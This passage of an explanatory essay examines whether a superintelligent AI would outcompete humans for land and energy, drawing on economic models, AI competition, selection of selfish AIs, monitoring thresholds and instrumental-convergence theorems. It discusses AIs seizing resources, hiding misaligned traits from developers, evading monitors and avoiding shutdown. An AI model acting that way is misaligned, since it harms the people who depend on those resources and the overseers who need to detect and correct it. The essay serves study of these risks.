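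Korinek and Suh then simulate four futures. In the mildest scenario, machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and wages and output both rise at roughly the pace of the past century. If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before that point. If full automation takes 5 years, the collapse comes after about 3. With the model's parameters, the wage is about 1.4 at the start and 0.5 after the collapse, while the economy goes on to grow by 18 percent a year. In the remaining scenario, a burst of automation still leaves many tasks that machines can't do. Wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make people scarce again. That recovery depends on there being tasks that only people can do, and an ASI would leave none.

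In all these simulations, people can build as much capital as they want. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, such as land or minerals, that receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the mildest scenario, and after 25 years people are no longer scarce. Each additional machine has less land and fewer minerals to work with, so machines earn less and less, until their earnings only just cover wear and the return that investors require. A worker then earns the same as a machine, which with the model's parameters is 0.14 rather than 0.5.

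Much of the disagreement with Restrepo comes from this fixed input. In his main model, land and energy never limit computing, so each added unit of computing produces the same output, and the wage of the person it could replace doesn't fall. If land or energy does limit computing, the value of computing falls, and wages fall with it.

A shortage of computing itself would probably be temporary, because people can make more chips, whereas Smith's case for human jobs needs the shortage to last. Korinek and Suh consider a group of tasks that AI has just learned to do but for which no computing capacity exists yet. People carry on doing these tasks at first. As companies build data centres, wages fall together with the price of computing until there is enough computing to replace people in all of the tasks. If other work is left for people, wages then start to recover. Computing continues to earn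 more than other capital until further building brings its returns down to the same level.

Automated research could change this outcome. In another version of the model, AI improves technology so quickly that output and wages both rise without limit. Korinek and Suh think fixed inputs would eventually slow this growth, but they don't model automated research and fixed inputs together, so their results don't show how long it would last.

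### AIs that buy resources for themselves

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, drops the assumption that humans own the machines and collect their earnings. In his model, humans and machines both supply labour, and both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply. A machine needs electricity and parts as a person needs food, whether or not the machine is conscious.

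Machines could buy chips and power from other machines, so the economy would keep running even if people had no wages. A common objection is that companies then couldn't sell anything, but Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy needs humans as customers.

In one numerical version of his model, some land supports 100 people, who each need 1 unit of food a year. They produce 100 units, half of which goes to wages and half to rent. If they own the land equally, each person gets half a unit from work and half from rent. Then machines arrive that do four times as much work as a person for the same upkeep. They multiply until one more machine would not earn enough to cover its upkeep. By then, output has doubled to 200 units, total rent has doubled to 100, and a person's wage has halved to a quarter of a unit.

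With the same technology and the same land, the outcome depends on who owns the land. If humans still own all of it, their wages and rent can now support 133 people. If the machines own it, they spend the rent on more machines, and competition pushes the wage down to an eighth of a unit, which is too little for any human to live on.

Korinek proves that in his model, if machines keep improving, human wages and the human population both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. Either machines own nothing and earn only their upkeep, or AI has no use for any of the fixed inputs that human goods require, or AI needs some product that only human labour can help to make. The third condition would not hold for an ASI, which could by definition make everything itself. The second would not hold either, because even if an ASI ran in deserts where no crop will grow, it would still use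 energy, which people need for nearly everything they consume. Human survival alongside an ASI in this model therefore depends mainly on who owns the land and the energy.

AIs could acquire property lawfully. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) mentions superior productivity and greater patience as ways to do this. Suppose an AI starts with 1 percent of all wealth, earns 5 percent a year and reinvests everything, while humans earn the same return and spend it. After about 94 years the AI owns as much as all humans together. Humans who live on the rent from their land keep the land, but they own a shrinking share of everything else.

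A small group of humans could also outbid everyone else. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz considered a future in which the wealthiest people buy enhancements that make them far more productive than others, according to the Darden School of Business, where Korinek teaches. Unenhanced people would then face much the same competition for scarce resources from enhanced people as they would from machines.

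### What happened to the horses

Horses once seemed as secure in their work as people do. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railways were spreading at the time. Then cars and tractors arrived. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives these figures:

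| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million |

A 1943 study in the American South found that replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating cost per acre by up to half for some jobs. Many of the unwanted animals were slaughtered. Between 1948 and 1958, inspected plants made animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, from about 40 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms.

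The horses that remained still had a comparative advantage in some work. In 1956 about 85 percent of them did at least one day of farm work, usually pulling light equipment on small farms that couldn't justify the cost of a tractor. Horses pulled the planters on about 12 percent of the acreage planted with corn and cotton planters. But two-thirds of the farms that used horses did so on fewer than ten days that year. The theorem of comparative advantage held throughout, but there was far too little work to justify feeding 26 million horses. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) warns that people without property could reach the same point, where an additional worker produces less than it costs to support them.

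The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1966 that machines might replace human workers as they had replaced horses. US unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982, which seemed to support him, but according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the long upward trend in unemployment then stopped. People had moved into other work. Steckel and White's study of farm mechanisation reports that the number of Americans working on farms fell from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later, while the population more than tripled.

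*What About the Horses?* attributes the difference to people's ability to use machines. Food became much cheaper, but a farmer with a tractor produces so much that farming still pays, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. This explains the past century well, but it is less reassuring about an ASI, which could drive the tractor better than the farmer and also do any job the farmer might move to.

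The cost of staying alive might also differ between horses and humans. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* suggests that feed was half or less of a horse's upkeep, though the figure came from a chatbot. If so, cheaper oats would have done little to save horses. AI could reduce many of the costs of keeping a human alive, which weakens the comparison, but it is less likely to reduce the cost of land.

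Brynjolfsson and McAfee stress other differences between humans and horses. Horses owned nothing and could not vote or revolt, so people decided how many of them to keep. Humans own nearly all private wealth and can vote to share it out. They can also ban some kinds of automation, and they want some services to come from other humans. These differences would matter even if an ASI did every job better. But property helps only people who have some, and voting helps only if the government still answers to voters.

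### New jobs and human-made services

Automation has always led to new kinds of work, and some economists expect it to continue doing so. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* rejects the conclusion that only owners of AI chips, power plants or land would have an income, and notes that people have long made such predictions. The history of automation is evidence against these predictions for machines that can do only part of what people can do. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly combine basic mental tasks that people already performed. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, involves deciding what one wants, writing it down, and reading and judging the answer. A machine that can perform all such basic tasks can do the new job as soon as the job exists.

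A stronger reply is that some customers care whether a human does the work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention theatre, sport, coaching and the regular customers of a bar. Korinek and Suh include "nostalgic jobs" in their model, such as those of priests and judges, which a society may keep for humans after machines can do them. In the model, wages keep growing if there are enough of these jobs, even when machines can do every task. Korinek and Suh also explain why such jobs might disappear. People might find it hard to justify human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer, and customers may one day be unable to tell a robot from a person.

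These services also need customers with money. Suppose the residents of a town earn their living by teaching, entertaining and cutting hair for one another, but each pays $130 a day to outside landowners for housing, food and energy. The town runs out of money unless it can sell something to outsiders. If the landowners are people who like live music and human barbers, the town may do well. If an ASI owns the land and has no such tastes, the residents can work all day and still be unable to pay.

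A government could also keep wages up by slowing automation. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a planner follows the 20-year path to AGI for 14 years and then holds automation back to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages keep rising exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost everything that full automation would have produced. Automating and sharing the proceeds would support workers with far less lost output, provided that the people who control the machines agree to share.

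### Low wages with and without property

None of these models implies that people must be poor when wages are low. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, government support or charity, though he does not rule out that they will lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. In the example with 133 people, the wage covers only a quarter of what a person needs, and everyone survives on income from rent.

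Tenants and buyers can be outbid, but a family that owns a house, a field and a few solar panels doesn't have to match anyone's offer for them. If an AI company offers a hundred times the old price, the family can sell or stay. High property taxes or debts could force a sale, but the offer alone can't. This protection lasts only as long as courts or governments enforce ownership against a much more capable party.

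Most people don't own that much. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 percent of its wealth. They suggest a "robot dividend" modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays each eligible resident a yearly share. In 2014 the payment was $1,884, or about $5 a day. The translator who earns $20 a day and has daily costs of $130 would need more than twenty times that to cover the difference. An automated economy could be rich enough to pay it, but her dividend would have to keep rising as bidding pushed up the price of land.

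Restrepo suggests either taxing the gains from computing to pay for a universal income or treating computing as a public resource and distributing what it earns. Korinek lists a regular subsistence income, efforts to steer technology, and a "human reservation", meaning property that only humans may hold. People with a cash income would still have to bid against AI for what they need. Reserving farmland or a share of electricity for humans would keep it out of the bidding altogether, and Smith's legal limit on data centres would do so in part. Reserving land and energy would, however, leave less for the rest of the economy.

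## How a more capable system can lose to its rivals

AI companies outbid farmers and tenants for land and power because their machines got more out of each unit. But an AI that does every task better than humans can also lose customers and resources. A cheaper system may undercut it, an AI it built may turn on it, or rivals may combine against it or copy its methods. It may also grow too slowly because it spends resources on others. In nearly all of these cases the winner is another AI, or people with their own AIs, so its defeat would not by itself leave more for everyone else.

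### A cheaper rival

Suppose one AI system makes 10 units of a product an hour and costs $50 an hour to run, while a weaker system makes 4 units an hour and costs $10. Each unit costs $5 from the stronger system and $2.50 from the weaker one. A customer who needs 20 units within the hour can run two copies of the stronger system for $100 or five copies of the weaker one for $50. If the weaker system's units are good enough, the stronger system loses the customer unless its running cost falls to $25 an hour.

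Whether this is a real defeat depends on what the $50 represents. If it is what the same chips could earn in an hour designing medicines, their owner loses nothing by leaving this market to the weaker system, just as the AI doctor in Smith's example leaves the patient to the human. But if it is the hourly bill for electricity and hardware, and no other customer will cover it, the owner will switch the stronger system off.

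Humans could in principle undercut the stronger AI, but the weaker AI makes that harder. If the stronger AI were the only competitor, a person who makes one unit an hour could charge up to $5 for it. Once the weaker AI is on sale, that person can charge at most $2.50.

A low price matters less when mistakes are expensive. Suppose one in 100 of the weaker system's units fails, and one in 10,000 of the stronger system's. If a failure costs the customer $100, the weaker system is still cheaper, at $3.50 a unit against $5.01, including the expected cost of failures. If a failure costs $1,000, the weaker system's units cost $12.50 and the stronger system's $5.10. The stronger system is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than about $253. It also wins contests with only one prize, such as a race to patent a drug, and wins when a problem is too hard for any number of weaker systems to solve together.

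The stronger system could also try to redesign itself to be cheaper, since an ASI is by definition a better AI engineer than any human. If it found a version of itself that makes 4 units for $8, that version would win the customers back. But the original would gain only if the new version kept serving the original's goals, and it might not.

### Agents it cannot control

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that this doubt could stop an AI from seizing power at all. His example is the paperclip AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Gans places it in a "jungle" economy, where a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without trade. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it ends up with everything.

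But an AI has to use resources to acquire such strength. Suppose 100 people, ranked from weakest to strongest, each hold 10 units. If overpowering each additional person takes 6 units, the AI gains 4 units every time and continues until it has taken everything. If it instead takes 0.2 units to overpower the weakest person and 0.2 more for each person after that, overpowering the fiftieth takes 10 units, which is all that person has. The AI then stops and leaves the stronger half alone. So even an AI with an unlimited appetite for resources can stop partway, if the next seizure would use more than it brings in. Gans also points out that an AI that starts with nothing must find someone it can overpower without using any resources, or begin with persuasion or trade.

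His main argument also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip AI starts with no power, so this specialist would be stronger. Because its goal is power, the specialist would take everyone's resources, including the paperclip AI's. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it leaves the specialist switched off and makes some paperclips rather than none. It does switch on research AIs, because they have no power to take anything and it can withhold resources from them.

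Gans concludes that such an AI would get resources only through voluntary trade and could not leave humans worse off. The conclusion about trade follows from his assumptions, but the one about welfare is too strong, because an AI that buys everything lawfully can still outbid tenants for land and heating.

One objection is that the paperclip AI could build a specialist whose goal is to hand over whatever it takes. Gans answers that the specialist would have to switch itself off when the job was done. If it saw any chance that its maker might still need it, or need it to be stronger, it would stay on and keep gathering power with resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. Gans has no firm answer to the objection that an AI might improve itself directly and keep its original goals. He accepts that an AI that can do this may take everything. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial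 Superintelligence*, avoids the issue by assuming an ASI strong enough to control any agent it employs.

Gans also treats the loss of control as certain, but even a small chance of keeping control can change the AI's decision. Suppose the paperclip AI expects to make 100 tonnes of paperclips without a specialist, 10,000 tonnes with one it can control, and none with one it can't. If it cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it will switch the specialist on whenever its chance of keeping control is above 1 percent. An ASI would also be better than humans at building AIs with the right goals, though it may still not be good enough. Gans's argument therefore works best for an AI that is capable but does not yet know how to make a trustworthy successor. Such an AI might wait, or it might misjudge the risk and lose to the AI it built.

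### Rivals who resist

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers several superintelligent AIs that share a world, and gives another reason why one efficient agent might not absorb everything. As a paperclip AI takes more of the world's resources, it values each additional paperclip less, while the other agents gain more from stopping it. At some point the others together care more about stopping production than the paperclip AI cares about continuing.

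An AI with an insatiable goal might value the billionth paperclip as much as the first, so only growing resistance from its rivals could stop it. That resistance may come too late. Suppose the AI gets 1.5 times as much fighting strength from each unit of resources as its rivals do. With 30 percent of all resources, its strength is 45 against their combined 70. At 40 percent the two sides are equal at 60, and at 50 percent the AI leads by 75 to 50. Its rivals have the most to gain from stopping it when they are about to lose everything, but by then they are too weak. They would have to act together before it reached 40 percent, when each might still hope to leave the fighting to the others.

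### Rivals who copy

A group of humans with good AIs of their own might not need to stop an unaligned AI if they could grow as fast as it does. This idea is called the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof in game theory. In some games an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy too. Paul Christiano (2019) applies this idea to AI in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would give the humans about as much influence. He means flexible influence, such as money, computing power or energy, which people can put to many uses later.

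Suppose unaligned AIs control 1 percent of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99 percent with the help of aligned AIs that are just as capable. If the unaligned AIs find an investment that grows by 10 percent a year, the aligned AIs can make the same investment, and the shares stay at 99 and 1 percent. The unaligned AIs could then be far more capable than any person and still never control more than 1 percent.

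The copying has to be good, but small failures take a long time to matter. If human resources grow by 9 percent a year and the unaligned AIs' by 10 percent, the AIs need about 500 years to catch up. If human resources grow by only 5 percent, the AIs need about 99 years.

Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, not as a forecast. It could support, for example, an argument that a particular kind of aligned AI would lead to an acceptable future. In the comments, Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, suggested treating it as a goal, and Christiano agreed that the goal needed its own name.

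The discussion under the post covers several ways the assumption could fail. People who care less than an unaligned AI about the distant future will spend more now and invest less. Christiano thought this might give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's value. Christiano also worried that people would hand their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. That would be worse than dropping out of the competition, since it would add to the unaligned side's share.

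Dai's main objection was that an aligned AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes. If an owner insists on a bad investment, a deferential AI makes it, while an unaligned AI makes the best investment it can find and may profit from the owner's error. The owner may also not understand a subtle strategy well enough to let the AI copy it. Christiano answered that users wouldn't have to give such narrow orders. They could tell an AI to make money and keep them in control of it, and the AI would know as much as unaligned AIs do about which resources are worth having. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier work described AIs with much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow instructions to show that the AI was safe and on broad ones to show that it could compete. Christiano replied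 that the narrow tasks were for a step in training and did not describe the AI people would finally use.

Whether a more capable AI would lose to its rivals is unsettled, but it probably depends on how much people are willing to delegate to it. An owner who approves every trade will fall behind, while one who approves only the general plan may keep up but has to trust the AI with everything else.

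Humans also cannot usefully copy some strategies. An unaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered disease that kills people but does not harm machines. Humans would gain no leverage over the AI by making the same threat. The assumption is also no use if people can build capable AIs but not aligned ones, because they would have no aligned AI to carry out the copied strategies.

### Whether selection favours selfish AIs

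An AI that leaves part of its income to humans has less to invest than one that keeps everything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked more generally whether good values can compete over the long run with values better suited to spreading. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AIs that care about people would probably lose.

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ from one another, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Companies adapt AI systems to different purposes, build new systems from the designs and data of old ones, and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers. Internet Explorer had Microsoft's monopoly behind it, but people abandoned it as it became slow and incompatible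 with many sites, and Microsoft moved to a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

Suppose one company tells its AI not to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI may rarely break the law, but it has more options, so it does better whenever it could profit from an undetected crime. Competitors notice its results and copy it. They also check its work less and less, because checking costs money and months go by without a visible mistake. Hendrycks calls the resulting AIs selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whatever they intend. He concludes that it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs, because others would build less altruistic ones that out-compete them.

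The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders wanted them that way. When dogs attacked people, breeders killed the dogs or kept them from breeding. Selection made wild animals selfish because nobody was choosing among them, as developers do among AIs. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

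Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI development differs from natural selection in other ways. Engineers can foresee some of the effects of a change, make large leaps and borrow ideas from competitors, while evolution mostly makes small changes within separate family lines. But they don't claim that a domesticated AI must be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the AIs that are best at killing.

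Their analogy with dog breeding is weakest when an AI harms someone other than the buyer. A breeder loses business if a dog bites the customer, but a company may gain business if its AI quietly cheats strangers or gives nothing to the public. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation, and argue that ruthless competition need not make a technology dangerous. An airline whose planes often crash soon loses its passengers. Companies that sell AI would face similar pressure to avoid harming their own customers, but probably not to avoid harming others unless a government made them pay for it.

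An AI might also realise how developers are choosing and hide traits they dislike. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would do this only if it was already selfish, so hiding can't explain how selfishness arose. For natural selection to produce selfishness, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich have seen no convincing reason to expect that. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because an AI could become selfish in some other way, such as through a mistake in training, and then hide it.

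Both sides think it would be very dangerous if AIs began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026). In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises in open environments without such control. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry agrees with them that the danger could come before AI reaches human-level intelligence, but thinks it is further off than they suggest. Müller and his co-authors want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They add that AIs could evolve faster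 than organisms, because an AI can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design.

The breeding analogy fits today's AI well but an ASI much less well, because no breeder has ever had to control an animal that understood breeding better than they did.

### How much detection it takes

Mohseni restates the dispute as a quantitative, testable condition. In the model, each variant of an AI grows at a rate proportional to the resources it keeps. Aligned variants give a share x of their resources to humans, and misaligned variants give nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. On average, the aligned variant keeps 1 − x and the misaligned one keeps 1 − σq, so misaligned variants spread whenever σq is less than x.

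The table shows how many of 100 units each variant keeps when aligned variants leave 5 percent for humans and monitors remove half the resources of any misaligned variant they catch.

| Chance of detection | Aligned variant keeps | Misaligned variant keeps, on average | Misaligned variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95 | 90 | die out |
| 10% | 95 | 95 | neither gain nor lose |
| 5% | 95 | 97.5 | spread |

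With a 5 percent chance of detection, misaligned variants gain about 2.6 percent on aligned ones in each round of growth. If they start with 1 percent of all AI resources, they reach half after about 177 rounds. People would have about 177 years to respond if a round took a year, but only six months if it took a day. Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI could eventually pass within minutes.

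More generous AIs need more protection. If aligned variants left humans 30 percent of their resources, monitors who removed half of a caught variant's resources would have to catch more than 60 percent of misaligned variants. Harsher sanctions reduce the detection rate needed. Mohseni counts any loss as a sanction, including customers leaving or a developer retiring a model. Deleting a variant removes all its resources, so in the 5 percent example, a developer who deleted every misaligned variant it found would only need to catch more than one in 20. If developers select as breeders do, they could keep AIs aligned even with fairly poor detection, but they would have to delete misaligned systems even when those systems were making them money.

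Detection becomes harder if the monitors are AIs from the same population. In Mohseni's model, misaligned monitors don't catch anyone, so the chance of detection falls as misaligned variants spread. Suppose it is 20 percent when every monitor is aligned. When 40 percent of AIs are misaligned, it drops to 12 percent. Misaligned variants then lose 6 percent on average, more than the 5 percent that aligned variants give away, so the misaligned share still shrinks. When 60 percent are misaligned, the chance of detection is 8 percent and the average loss is 4 percent, so the misaligned share grows. This growth makes detection even less likely, and misaligned variants eventually take over.

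The tipping point between these outcomes is a misaligned share of 1 − x/(σq₀), where q₀ is the chance of detection when every monitor is aligned. If AIs become better at hiding and q₀ falls from 20 to 12 percent, the tipping point falls from one half to about 17 percent. A population with 30 percent misaligned AIs, which would previously have recovered, would then head for a takeover, even though no AI's goals had changed. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. That is hard with an ASI, since humans may not be able to follow what it does, and another AI of similar ability may share its developer and training.

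Mohseni also simulates a population of AIs that gradually becomes more capable and less dependent on humans. At the start, very highly aligned variants hold 80 percent of the resources, and variants with no concern for humans hold 1 percent. If the mix never changes, the average human becomes worse off than before AI about 75 percent of the way along the path. This happens at 68 percent with slow selection among the variants, 49 percent with medium selection and 29 percent with fast selection. The parameters are illustrative, so these figures aren't forecasts. But the decline comes earlier with faster selection or without the sanctions, and later with monitoring that keeps pace with capability.

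Aligned AIs could also lose ground to AIs that care about humans somewhat less. Mohseni points out that when several AIs care about humans, a gift to humans from one of them satisfies the others too, so each would rather another AI did the giving. Suppose two AIs each have 500 units of resources and share an income of 100 units a round in proportion to what they own. The more caring AI wants humans to have 30 units a round. The other would help if humans had almost nothing, but not when they are already getting 30. In the first round both AIs earn 50. The caring AI gives away 30 and saves 20, while the other saves all 50. After 18 rounds the caring AI's income has fallen below 30, so it no longer covers what the AI wants humans to have. Mohseni proves more generally that if even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to the level that leaves people no better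 off than before AI, or lower.

An AI with good values might avoid losing to selfish rivals by copying them, keeping everything while it grows and giving generously later. But people need food and heating in the meantime. And until it starts giving, monitors who judge AIs by what they leave to humans could not distinguish it from an AI that never intends to give anything.

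## Whether a superior agent would want the resources humans use

An AI will fight humans over a resource only if both want it. Humans are far more capable than deep-sea fish but rarely compete with them for anything. A superintelligent AI would need no food, air or mild weather, so it might have no use for much of what humans value. But it would need energy, raw materials and physical space, which humans need too. Whether it would want so much of these that too little was left for humans depends on its goals.

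### Why more resources help with most goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that capable AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and gather resources, because doing so helps with nearly every task. Nick Bostrom developed this in 2012 into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means improve an agent's chances of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel.

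Under the thesis, an AI could take resources that humans use without any malice toward them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. It might use up the Earth to build computers to work on the proof, even though its goal has nothing to do with people.

### What the theorems prove

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this idea mathematically. The model's universe consists of separate regions. An agent spends resources on actions in each region, and some actions yield further resources that it can use in any region. The agent scores the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there can change that region's score.

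Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and resources from there would let it do better elsewhere, then every best plan takes something from the region. For example, an AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi might reach 1,000 units of progress without touching a valley where people farm. If clearing the valley sets it back 5 units but yields energy worth 20, the AI can reach 1,015, so it clears the valley. They also prove a theorem about an agent that cares a little about the region. Such an AI would still clear the valley if the farms' survival were worth 10 units to it, because it gains 15 by clearing, but it would leave the farms alone if their survival were worth 20.

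An AI that cares about a region may still not care what the people there want. In a toy version of the model, each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent can burn a digit to get one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a zero into a one, and it wants as many ones as possible. Suppose humans live in a row that reads 0110 and want to keep it that way, while a second row reads 0000. An agent that counts only the second row burns all four human digits and fills the second row with ones. If it left the humans alone, it could make only two ones. An agent that counts both rows burns or changes the zeros in the human row, so the humans lose their pattern in both cases.

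The theorems apply to an agent that maximises a numerical score and can foresee everything its actions will do. In the model, other agents are only predictable features of a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems would have to rely on approximations. Their model describes what an AI would do if it could find a way to do it. Whether it would buy the valley or seize it depends on which takes fewer resources.

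Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) asked which actions would serve most goals. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also does. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or enter a room from which it can reach any of three other states. It cares only about where it ends up, and the four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in random order. Shutting down is best only if that state has the reward of 4, which is true in a quarter of the possible orders.

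Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that choose perfectly in a world with finitely many states. Suppose one choice leaves open the same options as another, or equivalent ones, and possibly more. Then at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among states favour the first choice as favour the second. They conclude that such agents would usually avoid shutdown. But land and energy do not appear in the theorem. As Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Turner and colleagues only conjectured that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

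### When useful resources are not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much of their time and probably fail. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and which would only delay the delivery by hoarding resources or redesigning itself.

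Gallow also considers an AI with randomly chosen desires. For any two plans, such an AI is as likely to prefer one as the other, though Gallow finds that it would tend to keep its desires, choose actions with more predictable results and prefer options that leave it more choices later. None of these tendencies clearly favours getting rid of humans. For instance, a world without people might offer an AI fewer choices, since other agents keep creating new decisions to make.

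One reply is that many plans can share a first step. Suppose an AI has ten possible plans, and nine of them require acquiring land first. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, acquiring land is the right first step nine times out of ten. Gallow's own result about keeping choices open supports this. But acquiring land could also start a war that rules out most of the plans, so how many it leaves open depends on the situation.

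*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the thesis. Suppose extra energy would let an agent do everything it could do before and also shift the odds slightly towards any outcome it likes. Tarsney proves that an agent that maximises expected value will then choose the extra energy, whatever its goals are, and will make some sacrifice or take some risk to get it. He concedes that few real choices are so simple, because most open up some possibilities and close off others.

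In those cases, nobody can predict the agent's choice without knowing its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a sixth. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the first option, because the second would leave a one-in-six chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a half chance of that outcome instead of a third.

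Tarsney expects the thesis to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost every goal. The thesis would therefore apply best to an ASI without serious rivals. He leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from others. If a group of friends will agree to whatever pizza any of them suggests, each has complete power over the order. Land and energy are different because one agent's use of them leaves less for others, so an agent that gains them often does so at someone else's expense unless it finds a new supply.

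Thorstad argues that even a general tendency to seek power would not be enough for catastrophe, because the agent would have to want power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Most people want money but would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests it understood the unstated limits of an instruction, but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what an ASI would do.

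Thorstad also questions arguments that predict an AI's behaviour from how many possible goals would favour it. Suppose an agent could enter a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep, and never leave. If the network were large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem would imply that most goals favour going there. One might reply that an intelligent agent would see that these states are all much the same, but then counting states is also a poor guide to whether it would accept shutdown. Thorstad adds that an AI gets its goals from training, so the number of other goals it might have had is little help in predicting its behaviour.

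These are good reasons to doubt that a real AI would resemble an agent with random goals. They are less reassuring about an ASI that gives human welfare no weight, because it would lack the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. It might still leave humans alone if its goals required very few resources.

### Satiable and insatiable goals

A goal is satiable if, past some point, more resources don't help achieve it. Suppose an AI only wants to keep an archive running, which takes 1 megawatt. A second megawatt is worth nothing to it, so it has no reason to take one from a town. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible has an insatiable goal. If every megawatt yields a trillion digits a day, the millionth megawatt is worth as much to it as the first.

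Some goals sound modest but can never be fully satisfied. Suppose the first AI wants the archive to be as safe as possible, and each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of failing. With two copies, the chance of losing everything is one in 10,000, and with three it is one in a million. An AI that cares about nothing else always has a reason to make another copy. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. A fourth copy would promote the archive's safety, but it would lower the chance of losing everything by less than one in a million. If the AI also cared slightly about leaving land to others, it would soon stop making copies.

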